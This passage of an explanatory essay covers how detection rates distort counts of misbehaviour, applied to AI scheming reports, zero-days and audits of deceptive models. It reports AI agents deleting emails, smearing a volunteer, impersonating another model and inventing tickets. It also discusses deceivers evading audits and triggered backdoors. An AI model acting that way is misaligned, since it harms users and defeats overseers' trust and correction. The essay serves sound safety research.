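| Twice the detection rate | 400 | 0.20 | 80 |
| Three times the detection rate, a third fewer cases | 267 | 0.30 | 80 |
| Half the detection rate, four times as many cases | 1,600 | 0.05 | 80 |

More searchers and better tools raise d, while adversaries who adapt lower it. A new disclosure rule makes more of the caught cases public, which affects a count of published cases in the same way as a higher d. A wider definition of the behaviour raises the count even if nobody acts differently. N can also rise because there are more users, while prevalence stays the same. If a platform doubles in size and 1% of its accounts are still fake, it has twice as many fake accounts.

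The count can also mislead for several years after a detector improves, if cases continue until someone catches them. Suppose 100 new cases begin each year. The old detector catches 10% of active cases a year, and the new one catches 40%.

| Year | Active cases | Caught |
|---|---|---|
| Last year of the old detector | 1,000 | 100 |
| First year of the new detector | 1,000 | 400 |
| Second year | 700 | 280 |
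| Third year | 520 | 208 |
| Long run | 250 | 100 |

The count quadruples at first because the new detector is clearing a backlog of undetected cases. It then falls back to 100, even though d is still four times as high as before, because the number of active cases has fallen by three quarters. In the long run, investigators catch as many cases each year as begin each year, whatever the value of d.

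### Scheming in the wild

The best-known trend in AI misbehaviour comes from screenshots that users post online. For *Scheming in the wild*, Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026) of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a London think tank, searched the social media platform X for signs of scheming. They define scheming as the covert pursuit of misaligned goals (goals that differ from what a system's users or developers want). They collected posts that mentioned AI, contained a word for scheming or an expression of shock, and included an image or a link to a shared chat. Between 12 October 2025 and 12 March 2026 they found 3,391,950 such posts. A cheap language model, instructed to keep borderline posts, cut these to 183,420.

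A stronger model, Claude Opus 4.6, then scored each remaining post from 0 to 9. To score 5, a post needed a transcript or screenshot that clearly showed behaviour that looked misaligned or covert, and an ordinary error had to be the less likely explanation. The evidence could still be partial or the behaviour minor. The model was instructed to choose the lower score when in doubt. 895 posts scored 5 or more. Many were duplicate reports of the same events, including 112 about one agent that deleted a user's emails. Merging the duplicates left 698 incidents.

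| Score | Incidents |
|---|---|
| 5 | 516 |
| 6 | 152 |
| 7 | 29 |
| 8 | 1 |
| 9 | 0 |

The incident that scored 8 involved an agent that submitted code to matplotlib, a widely used software library. When a volunteer rejected the code, the agent published a blog post accusing him of prejudice. Most incidents were much milder, and nearly three quarters only just met the threshold. A threshold of 6 would have left 182 incidents. Misalignment or covertness alone was enough for inclusion, so the total of 698 is not a count of scheming in the strict sense.

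The researchers found 65 incidents in the first month and 319 in the last, a 4.9-fold rise, much too large to be chance. Over the same period, the number of posts that passed the first screening rose 1.7-fold, from 31,159 to 53,449. Dividing 4.9 by 1.7 gives about 2.9, so incidents became nearly three times as common among posts discussing scheming.

This division removes the effect of people's growing readiness to report incidents, if that readiness grew in step with general discussion. But the result depends on which posts are used to measure general discussion. Posts that mentioned AI with any negative reaction rose only 1.3-fold, and dividing by that figure gives a rise of almost fourfold.

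A constant false-alarm rate can't explain the trend. Even if all 65 incidents in the first month were false alarms, the same rate would have produced only about 112 of the last month's incidents, leaving about 207 unexplained. The same model scored every post, so improvements in the scoring tool can't explain the trend either. But the false-alarm rate, f, could have risen if people had begun posting ordinary errors that looked more sinister. The researchers compared the model's scores with those of two experts on 52 hand-picked posts. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance, agreement was 0.77 between the model and the experts' consensus, and 0.70 between the two experts. This suggests that the model judges posts much as experts do. But the sample is too small to measure f when only about one screened post in 200 counts as an incident.

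The figure of 2.9 doesn't account for growth in the use of AI. Use of AI agents probably grew quickly during those five months, when the agent software OpenClaw and several models built for long tasks came out. An agent that can delete files also has more ways to disobey than a chatbot does. If the number of agent sessions tripled and readiness to post rose 1.7-fold, the rate of incidents per session would hardly have changed, since 4.9 / (3 × 1.7) is 0.96. The rise in incidents would still matter for total harm, but judging whether the models are getting worse requires the rate per session, which Shaffer Shane and colleagues acknowledge they can't calculate without knowing the total number of interactions.

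Users' willingness to post transcripts may also have grown faster than general discussion. After a dramatic incident spreads online, other users may check their own logs and share things they would previously have ignored. Developers at companies often can't share transcripts, so a shift in use from firms to hobbyists would also raise the count.

This count omits incidents that no user noticed. In several of the published examples, the user learned of a deception because the AI system admitted it. One agent pretended to be a different model for seven hours before it confessed. Another system spent months inventing review queues and ticket numbers, and admitted this when the user confronted it. If later models deceive users as often but confess less, the count will fall.

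The centre recorded 158 incidents in June 2026 and 306 in July, according to *报告称2026年已记录1664起AI失控事件，7月环比增93.76%* (2026), a report on the Chinese technology site IT之家. The News International's *AI 'loss of control' cases nearly double in a month* (2026) presents this as a record pace. But July's daily rate, 9.9 incidents, was almost the same as the 10.0 recorded in February and March. By July, incidents had risen fivefold since October and nearly doubled since June, but had not risen since late winter. The rate of misbehaviour is unlikely to have halved by June and then doubled within a month. Changes in use, in posting habits or in the centre's own methods are more plausible causes of such a fast swing.

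We can be fairly confident that credible reports of misbehaving AI became much more common on X between October 2025 and March 2026, but the evidence that models became more inclined to misbehave is weak.

### Zero-day attacks

Computer security offers a clearer example of a count that rose because of better detection. In *A Year in Review of 0-days Used In-the-Wild in 2021* (2022), Maddie Stone, who worked on Google's Project Zero security team, counted 58 zero-days, or software flaws that attackers had exploited before the public knew of them. The count was 25 in 2020, and the previous record was 28, in 2015. Stone attributed the jump mainly to better detection and disclosure.

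The evidence on disclosure is strong. In November 2020, Apple began stating in its security notices whether attackers had already exploited a flaw, and Google's Android team did the same in January 2021. Twelve of the 58 flaws came from anonymous reporters and would probably have stayed unknown without those notices. The breakdown below uses Stone's figures.

| Who found the flaw | 2020 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
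| The company that made the product | 5 | 17 |
| Anonymous reporters, known through the new notices | 0 | 12 |
| Other outsiders | 20 | 29 |
| Total | 25 | 58 |

The first two rows account for 24 of the 33 additional flaws. The rise in the first row is harder to interpret, because a company will find more attacks on its products if it searches harder or if there are more attacks to find. Stone also notes that the number of people and organisations credited with a discovery doubled from 10 to 20, and calls this a very rough measure. This count has the same weakness. Searchers get credit only when they find something, so more attacks would add names to the list even if nobody searched harder.

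The increase from 20 to 29 among other outsiders may partly reflect growth in the attacks themselves. Google's *How we protect users from 0-day attacks* (2021), published halfway through the record year, said that attackers were using more zero-days and also pointed to greater detection and disclosure. The new notices explain about a third of the rise. Dividing the rest between N and d is a matter of judgement, and Stone says nobody can know what share of zero-days goes undetected.

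The trend also depends on whether one counts flaws or campaigns. Five of the 58 flaws were in Microsoft's Exchange email server, where researchers had recorded none before, but attackers used all five in two campaigns. Stone therefore advises against judging a product's security by the number of zero-days found in it. If attackers need four flaws to break in instead of one, the product is harder to attack but adds more to the count.

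The latest year's count is also usually the least complete, because researchers keep adding to the totals for past years, and this can make a steady trend look like a recent fall. ThaiCERT's *Researchers Reveal 75 Zero-Day Vulnerabilities Exploited in 2024* (2025) gives Google's totals as 98 for 2023 and 75 for 2024. *Look What You Made Us Patch* (Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues, 2026) gives revised totals of 100 and 78, and 90 for 2025. The rise to 90 is 15% from the revised 78 and 20% from the original 75. The 20% figure is fairer because investigators had about the same time to find each year's attacks.

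The team doing the searching also changed. Google's *The ups and downs of 0-days* (2023) announced that the work was moving from Project Zero to a team with more resources. Charrier and colleagues see a trend towards stability, because the annual count has stayed between 60 and 100 since 2021. A stable number of attacks would produce that pattern, but so would a growing number if attackers were getting better at hiding them.

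### Removed influence operations

Platforms' counts of removed influence operations depend on how many operations there are, what share the platform catches and what share it publishes. Meta's usual headline figure is its total since public reporting began, which can only go up, so it can't show whether influence operations are becoming more common. Annual figures would be more useful, though they would still rise when operators divide the same work among more campaigns, as those behind Doppelganger may have done.

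Cuts in reporting have the opposite effect. Since Twitter no longer offers its archive of removed operations, a chart based on it would show none in recent years, however many are active. Similarly, if a platform caught 20 operations every year but cut the number it published from 18 to 6, its published count would fall by two thirds.

Cutting outsiders' access to data can also lower the detection rate. Without Twitter's data on posting apps, outsiders will probably find fewer campaigns that share a supplier, so they will have less to report even if the platform's own investigators work as hard as before.

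### Flat or falling counts

The number of detections can stay the same while the number of cases doubles, if the detection rate halves. If 400 people betray their employers and investigators catch 20%, the count is 80, and it is still 80 if 800 people do so and investigators catch 10%. A falling detection rate is a realistic concern for AI systems, since Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) report in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that models are becoming harder to monitor, in some respects faster than the UK AI Security Institute had expected.

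Falling counts are especially ambiguous after a crackdown. Suppose a platform introduces a new detector that catches 120 of 400 covert accounts in the first year and 40 the next. The detector may still catch 30% of accounts but have scared off most operators, leaving about 133 accounts. Or all 400 may still be active and their operators may have learned to avoid the detector, so that d has fallen to 10%. The platform should keep the detector in the first case but needs a new one in the second.

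The platform can get a clue from the methods of the operators it catches. If all 40 accounts are of a crude kind that used to be a small minority, the better operators have either left or adapted. The platform would still need outside evidence to tell which, such as whether commercial suppliers still sell the better kind of account.

### Separating the number of cases from the detection rate

One way to make counts comparable is to keep the search effort fixed. Each year, a platform could give the same number of investigators the same tools and the same number of hours to examine a random sample of accounts. Other teams could use newer tools if their detections were left out of the trend. Language models make it easier to apply the same criteria every year, since a developer can keep an old version and rerun it. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a related effort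 in which researchers use language models to classify reports from a public database of AI incidents. They compared eight models with expert reviewers. Using the same classifier throughout removes drift in how people judge reports, but the counts can still change if people start reporting different kinds of incidents.

Fixed effort also doesn't hold d constant if adversaries improve. Investigators can measure d each year by planting test cases. The NATO researchers come close to this by repeatedly buying fake engagement. In their tests, the average share of fake accounts removed rose from 13% in 2024 to 50% in 2025. If those rates applied to a platform's other fake accounts, its removals would almost quadruple even if the number of fakes stayed the same. If removals only doubled, the number of fakes would have fallen by nearly half.

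Measuring a change in d takes many planted cases. If investigators plant 200 each year and find 40 the first year and 60 the second, d has risen 1.5-fold, with a 95% interval from about 1.06 to 2.13. If detections of real cases doubled over the same period, the change in the actual number of cases could be anywhere from a 6% fall to an 89% rise, before allowing for chance in the detection counts.

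Investigators also face a trade-off in choosing which cases to plant. If they plant identical cases every year, they can tell whether the detector has improved, but they will miss any fall in d caused by adversaries' new methods. If they update the cases to match those methods, they can estimate d for current adversaries but can't tell how much of any change in d comes from the detector. Planting some of each would answer both questions. Estimates of N should use the updated cases, provided the red team has kept up with real adversaries.

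Investigators who have kept old data can also run today's detector on it. Researchers did something similar when they searched old download records and found zero-day attacks that everyone had missed. The comparison is more informative if investigators also run last year's detector on this year's data. The following results are invented.

| | Cases found in last year's data | Cases found in this year's data |
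|---|---|---|
| Last year's detector | 40 | 24 |
| This year's detector | 100 | 80 |

The old detector found 40% fewer cases in this year's data than in last year's, and the new one found 20% fewer, even though the organisation's published counts would have doubled from 40 to 80. The steeper fall with the old detector suggests that some adversaries have learned to avoid it.

The stored data must include the cases that investigators removed at the time, or the old totals will be too low. The new detector's d may also be higher for last year's data than for this year's, because its developers probably used last year's caught cases to build it. In that case, some or all of the 20% fall may not be real. Investigators can check this by adding test cases to copies of both years' data and comparing the share that the new detector finds in each. The test cases for each year need to be modelled on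 that year's methods and kept from the developers.

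## What follows from searching and finding nothing?

Many searches detect nothing, which leaves no count to correct or trend to follow. A security service may vet a thousand employees without finding a spy, and an AI developer may review a million sessions without finding any deception. How reassuring this is depends on how many checks they made and how likely each check was to catch a real case.

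### The rule of three

Suppose a share p of all sessions shows the behaviour, and an inspector who never misses it checks n sessions at random. The chance that all n are clean is (1 − p)^n, which is close to e^(−np) when p is small. The 95% upper limit is the prevalence at which a clean result would have only a 5% chance of happening. Setting e^(−np) equal to 0.05 gives np = ln 20, or about 3, so

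upper limit on prevalence = 3/n

Statisticians call this the rule of three. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended it to surgeons reporting no deaths or complications from keyhole operations. After 100 operations without a complication, the true rate could still be as high as 3%. The paper gives the rule for groups of more than 30 patients, because it exaggerates the risk in smaller ones. For 10 patients it gives 30%, but the exact limit is 26%.

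A real inspector misses some cases. If the detection rate is d, a session leads to a detection with probability p × d, and the limit becomes

upper limit on prevalence = 3/(n × d)

| Detection rate d | Upper limit after a million clean sessions | Cases this would allow in a billion sessions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 per million | 3,000 |
| 0.5 | 6 per million | 6,000 |
| 0.1 | 30 per million | 30,000 |
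| 0.01 | 300 per million | 300,000 |

A clean search provides no information about d, so investigators have to measure it another way, such as by planting test cases. If they can't rule out a d of zero, they can't set any limit on prevalence. The checks also need to be independent and representative. A million sessions from one customer are weak evidence of how a model behaves with other customers.

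Williams and colleagues used a more cautious version of the rule to set their limit on new kinds of misbehaviour in GPT-5.4. It requires ten appearances of a new kind instead of one, and it covers up to ten new kinds at once by allowing a 0.5% chance of error for each instead of 5%. Together, these changes replace the 3 in the formula with 20, which raises the limit from 0.0004% to about 0.003% for the 700,000 conversations they searched. If the search could recognise only a tenth of the occurrences, the limit would be ten times higher.

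Such a search can easily miss very rare behaviour. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) states that the method can't be expected to measure anything rarer than one in 200,000 messages. A failure that happens once in ten million conversations has less than a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of a million.

The upper limit is also a poor substitute for an estimate. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* points out that combining several limits overstates the risk even more. Suppose a developer checks for ten kinds of misbehaviour, using a separate sample of 1,000 sessions for each, and finds none. The 95% upper limit for each kind is 0.3%, and adding the ten limits gives 3%. But the chance of finding nothing in all ten samples is e^(−1,000 × total rate), so the 95% limit on the total rate is only 0.3%.

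*The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* recommends stating one's actual beliefs as a prior and using the whole distribution that results. Priors meant to express no knowledge can give different estimates. After a million clean sessions with perfect detection, a flat prior gives an average rate of 1 per million, while the Jeffreys prior, another common choice, gives half that.

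### One suspect and one clean audit

A limit on prevalence is little help in deciding whether to trust a particular model or employee. That decision requires a prior probability of deception and a rule for updating it. Suppose the prior is 10% and the audit never accuses an honest model. Out of 1,000 models, 100 are deceptive. If d is 0.7, the audit catches 70 of them, and the other 30 pass along with the 900 honest ones. The probability that a model with a clean audit is deceptive is then 30/930, or about 3%. If d is 0.2, that probability is 80/980, or about 8%.

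This is Bayes' rule. With false alarms included, it is

probability after a clean audit = prior × (1 − d) / [prior × (1 − d) + (1 − prior) × (1 − f)]

False alarms make a clean result slightly less reassuring, because fewer honest models pass. With a detection rate d of 0.7 and a false-alarm rate f of 20%, the probability that a model that passes is concealing adversarial behaviour is 4%. The prior matters more. At the same d with no false alarms, a prior of 1% falls to 0.3%, and a prior of 50% falls to 23%. The detection rate is also uncertain, since success rates in auditing games with models trained to conceal something have ranged from about 22% to 75%.

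### Why repeating a test may add little

An audit usually misses a deceptive model for a reason that will apply again next time, such as the model recognising the test. Repeated clean audits are therefore weaker evidence than they would be if their errors were independent. With independent errors, three clean audits with a d of 0.7 would reduce a prior of 10% to 0.3%.

Suppose the 10% consists of an 8% chance that the model is an ordinary deceiver, which the audit catches seven times out of eight, and a 2% chance that it is a skilled one, which the audit never catches. The average detection rate is still 0.7, so the first clean audit lowers the probability of deception by as much as before, but later clean audits lower it much less.

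| Clean audits | Probability of deception if errors are independent | Probability of deception with two types | Skilled type's share of that probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 10% | 20% |
| 1 | 3.2% | 3.2% | 67% |
| 2 | 1.0% | 2.3% | 94% |
| 3 | 0.3% | 2.2% | 99% |
| 5 | 0.03% | 2.2% | almost 100% |

With two types, the probability never falls below about 2.2%, however often the auditors repeat the test. A different test would help more, even one that catches fewer deceivers overall. Suppose a second test catches half of skilled deceivers and no ordinary ones. If auditors used it first, it would catch only 10% of all deceivers. But after three clean results from the original test, a clean result from the second test would halve the probability to 1.1%.

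Tests that look different can still fail together. In *Returning to ARC*, Paul Christiano, who leads the Alignment Research Center, writes that he expects monitoring and control methods to break down once people can't recognise malicious behaviour even when someone points it out, and that he thinks this breakdown is highly correlated across methods. Three audits that all depend on a person understanding the same transcript might therefore provide little more evidence than one.

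### Does silence suggest innocence or skill?

People draw opposite conclusions from a long clean record. Some argue that it is reassuring, because investigators need to notice only one mistake to catch a deceiver. Others reply that a capable deceiver would produce the same record. Christiano writes that an AI that simply wanted to be deployed as widely as possible would do whatever it took to look aligned in all evaluations.

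The two sides disagree about how likely a deceiver would be to produce a clean record. The likelihood ratio is that probability divided by the probability that an honest model would produce one. Multiplying the prior odds of deception by this ratio gives the new odds. The table assumes that honest models always produce a clean record and that a deceiver has the same chance of being exposed in each session, independent of the other sessions.

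| Chance that one session exposes a deceiver | Likelihood ratio after a million clean sessions | Probability of deception, starting from 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.00005 | 0.0005% |
| 1 in a million | 0.37 | 3.9% |
| 1 in 10 million | 0.90 | 9.1% |
| 1 in a billion | 0.999 | 10.0% |

The reassuring argument is correct in the first row, and the sceptical argument is correct in the last. Evidence about how deceivers get exposed can show which row applies. For example, British officers in 1942 could infer a lot from finding no sign of uncontrolled agents, because such an agent's reports would probably have appeared in the German messages they were reading.

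Even in the last row, the clean record doesn't make deception more likely. A clean result would raise the probability of deception only if deceivers passed more often than honest models, meaning d was lower than f. In that case, a failed audit would be evidence of honesty. Anyone who treats a clean result as proof of a cover-up should therefore treat a failed audit as reassuring, which few people are willing to do.

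A clean record can change beliefs about what kind of deceiver might remain. In the two-type example, the audits almost rule out the ordinary type, which raises the probability of every other possibility in proportion. The chance that the model is a skilled deceiver rises from 2% to 2.2%, and the chance that it is honest rises from 90% to 97.8%. If the model is a deceiver, it is therefore probably a skilled one, but it is much more likely to be honest.

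### Kinds of behaviour that nobody has seen

An investigator who has found some kinds of misbehaviour may want to know how likely the next case is to be of a new kind. The statistician I. J. Good published an answer in 1953 and credited the idea to Alan Turing, with whom he had worked on breaking German codes. The Good-Turing estimate is

chance that the next case is of a new kind = kinds seen exactly once / total cases seen

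Suppose a developer has confirmed 200 incidents and sorted them into 30 kinds, 12 of which occurred only once. The chance that the next incident is of a new kind is then about 12/200, or 6%.

The formula works because the investigator nearly missed the kinds seen only once. If a kind makes up a share p of incidents, the chance of seeing it exactly once among n incidents is n × p × (1 − p)^(n−1). Dividing by n leaves p × (1 − p)^(n−1), which is the chance that the kind first appears in the nth incident. Adding this up over all kinds gives the chance that the nth incident is of a kind not seen before.

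The estimate doesn't measure how many unseen kinds there are or how harmful they might be. The 6% could be one fairly common kind or 600 very rare ones. The estimate also depends on how finely the developer sorts the incidents, because merging similar kinds leaves fewer that occurred once. Because the data contain only caught incidents, the estimate is the chance that the next *caught* incident is of a new kind, and kinds that the detector can't recognise don't affect it.

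The Good-Turing estimate mainly assumes that future cases come from the same source as past ones, and an adversary who waits for a rare moment breaks that assumption. Suppose an agent behaves well until it gets access to a bank's payment system, and then steals. No session before that moment contains a theft, however many investigators check. The estimate could be close to zero the day before the agent gets access, even though theft is about to become certain. The rule of three fails in the same way, because its limit applies only to the conditions under which investigators searched.

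### Estimating rare model behaviour without waiting for it

Unlike spy-catchers, AI researchers can run the model they are studying on the same request thousands of times, alter its internal activity and read the probability it gave to answers it didn't produce. Several groups have used this access to estimate rates too low for ordinary testing to measure.

In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave 313 harmful requests to five models. One model, Llama-3.1-8B, complied with 1.6% of the requests when it gave only its most likely answer. When it answered each request 10,000 times, with some randomness, it complied at least once with 74.0% of them. A single refusal was therefore weak evidence that the model would always refuse.

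To avoid generating so many answers, Angell and colleagues used importance sampling, which makes a rare event more common and then corrects for the change. They altered the model's internal activity to make it comply more often, and weighted each answer by how much less likely the original model was to give it. If the original complies once in 10,000 answers and the altered one once in five, each harmful answer counts, on average, as 1/2,000 of an answer. The results matched those of direct sampling but required 10 to 20 times fewer answers. However, the method relies on an AI judge to recognise harmful answers, and they warn that a sufficiently strong misaligned system could evade it. They also found that rewording a request could change the probability of a harmful answer from 5 in a trillion to 1.5 in a thousand.

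In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) tried to predict the worst response among many requests from a much smaller sample. They calculated the probability that each request would produce the unwanted behaviour, and found that the logarithm of the highest probability tends to shrink towards zero by the same factor with every tenfold increase in the number of requests. For example, if the highest probability is 10^(−8) among 100 requests and 10^(−6) among 1,000, the exponent has shrunk by a quarter, so the forecast is 10^(−4.5) for 10,000 requests and about 10^(−3.4), or one in 2,400, for 100,000.

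In tests on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information, Jones and colleagues used 900 requests to forecast the risk among 90,000, and 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual risk. They also forecast how often models would choose power-seeking or self-preserving answers to multiple-choice questions, but they caution that these answers may not reflect behaviour in open-ended situations. The forecasts depend on later requests resembling the sample, and the researchers did not test adversaries who adapt. A model that held back completely until a particular moment would show no rising pattern to extrapolate.

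The Alignment Research Center aims, more ambitiously, to estimate the rate of catastrophic behaviour without finding any input that causes it. Its *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* argues that even a deceptive model that is very good at recognising tests will probably make an occasional mistake. An honest model would almost never take a catastrophic action by accident, because such actions are complex. A rough estimate of a very low rate could therefore distinguish the two, even if the deceptive model failed only once in a trillion inputs and passed every feasible test.

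Researchers could estimate the rate of a catastrophe by studying the internal conditions it would require. If it required 20 features of the model to be active together, and each was active 1% of the time, the estimated rate would be 0.01^20, or 10^(−40). That calculation assumes the features are independent. If a single hidden decision switched on all 20 once in a million inputs, the true rate would be 10^(−6), and the method would greatly underestimate it unless researchers noticed the connection.

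*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) reports the programme's first experiments. Wu and Hilton tested several methods of estimating how often small language models would produce particular words, with true rates between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. They measured the true rates with about 4 billion runs and allowed each method about 65,000. Importance sampling worked best. Methods that extrapolated from the models' internal activity did less well but still beat ordinary sampling.

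Importance sampling depends on finding inputs that trigger the event, but a deceptive model might respond only to a trigger that nobody can find. Wu and Hilton suggest testing on a range of inputs wide enough to give every possible real input at least a tiny probability. Even a perfect estimate might then be hard to interpret. If a model misbehaved only when given a long secret password, its rate of misbehaviour over random inputs would be almost zero, but it would misbehave every time someone sent the password.

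Later work has improved the estimates without removing this problem. One approach breaks a rare event into more common steps, so that a one-in-a-billion event becomes nine steps with a probability of one in ten each. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) applied this approach to the internal activity of small models. The approach often beat the best earlier method of that kind when overestimates and underestimates counted about equally. When underestimates counted as much worse, the earlier method could do better because it tended to overestimate.

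In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) used similar steps to estimate how often GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 give extremely long answers. They had no access to the models' internals and used as few as 200 queries. They drew the prompts from an artificial distribution, and they say their figures do not estimate how often such answers occur in real use.

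The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* reports progress on simple neural networks with random weights. By analysing the weights without running the network, the researchers could sometimes estimate a probability to within 30%, even when it was 100 times too low to measure by sampling with similar computing effort. The method doesn't yet work on trained networks, the only ones that could deceive anyone. Christiano gives the centre about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before broadly superhuman AI makes its work obsolete.
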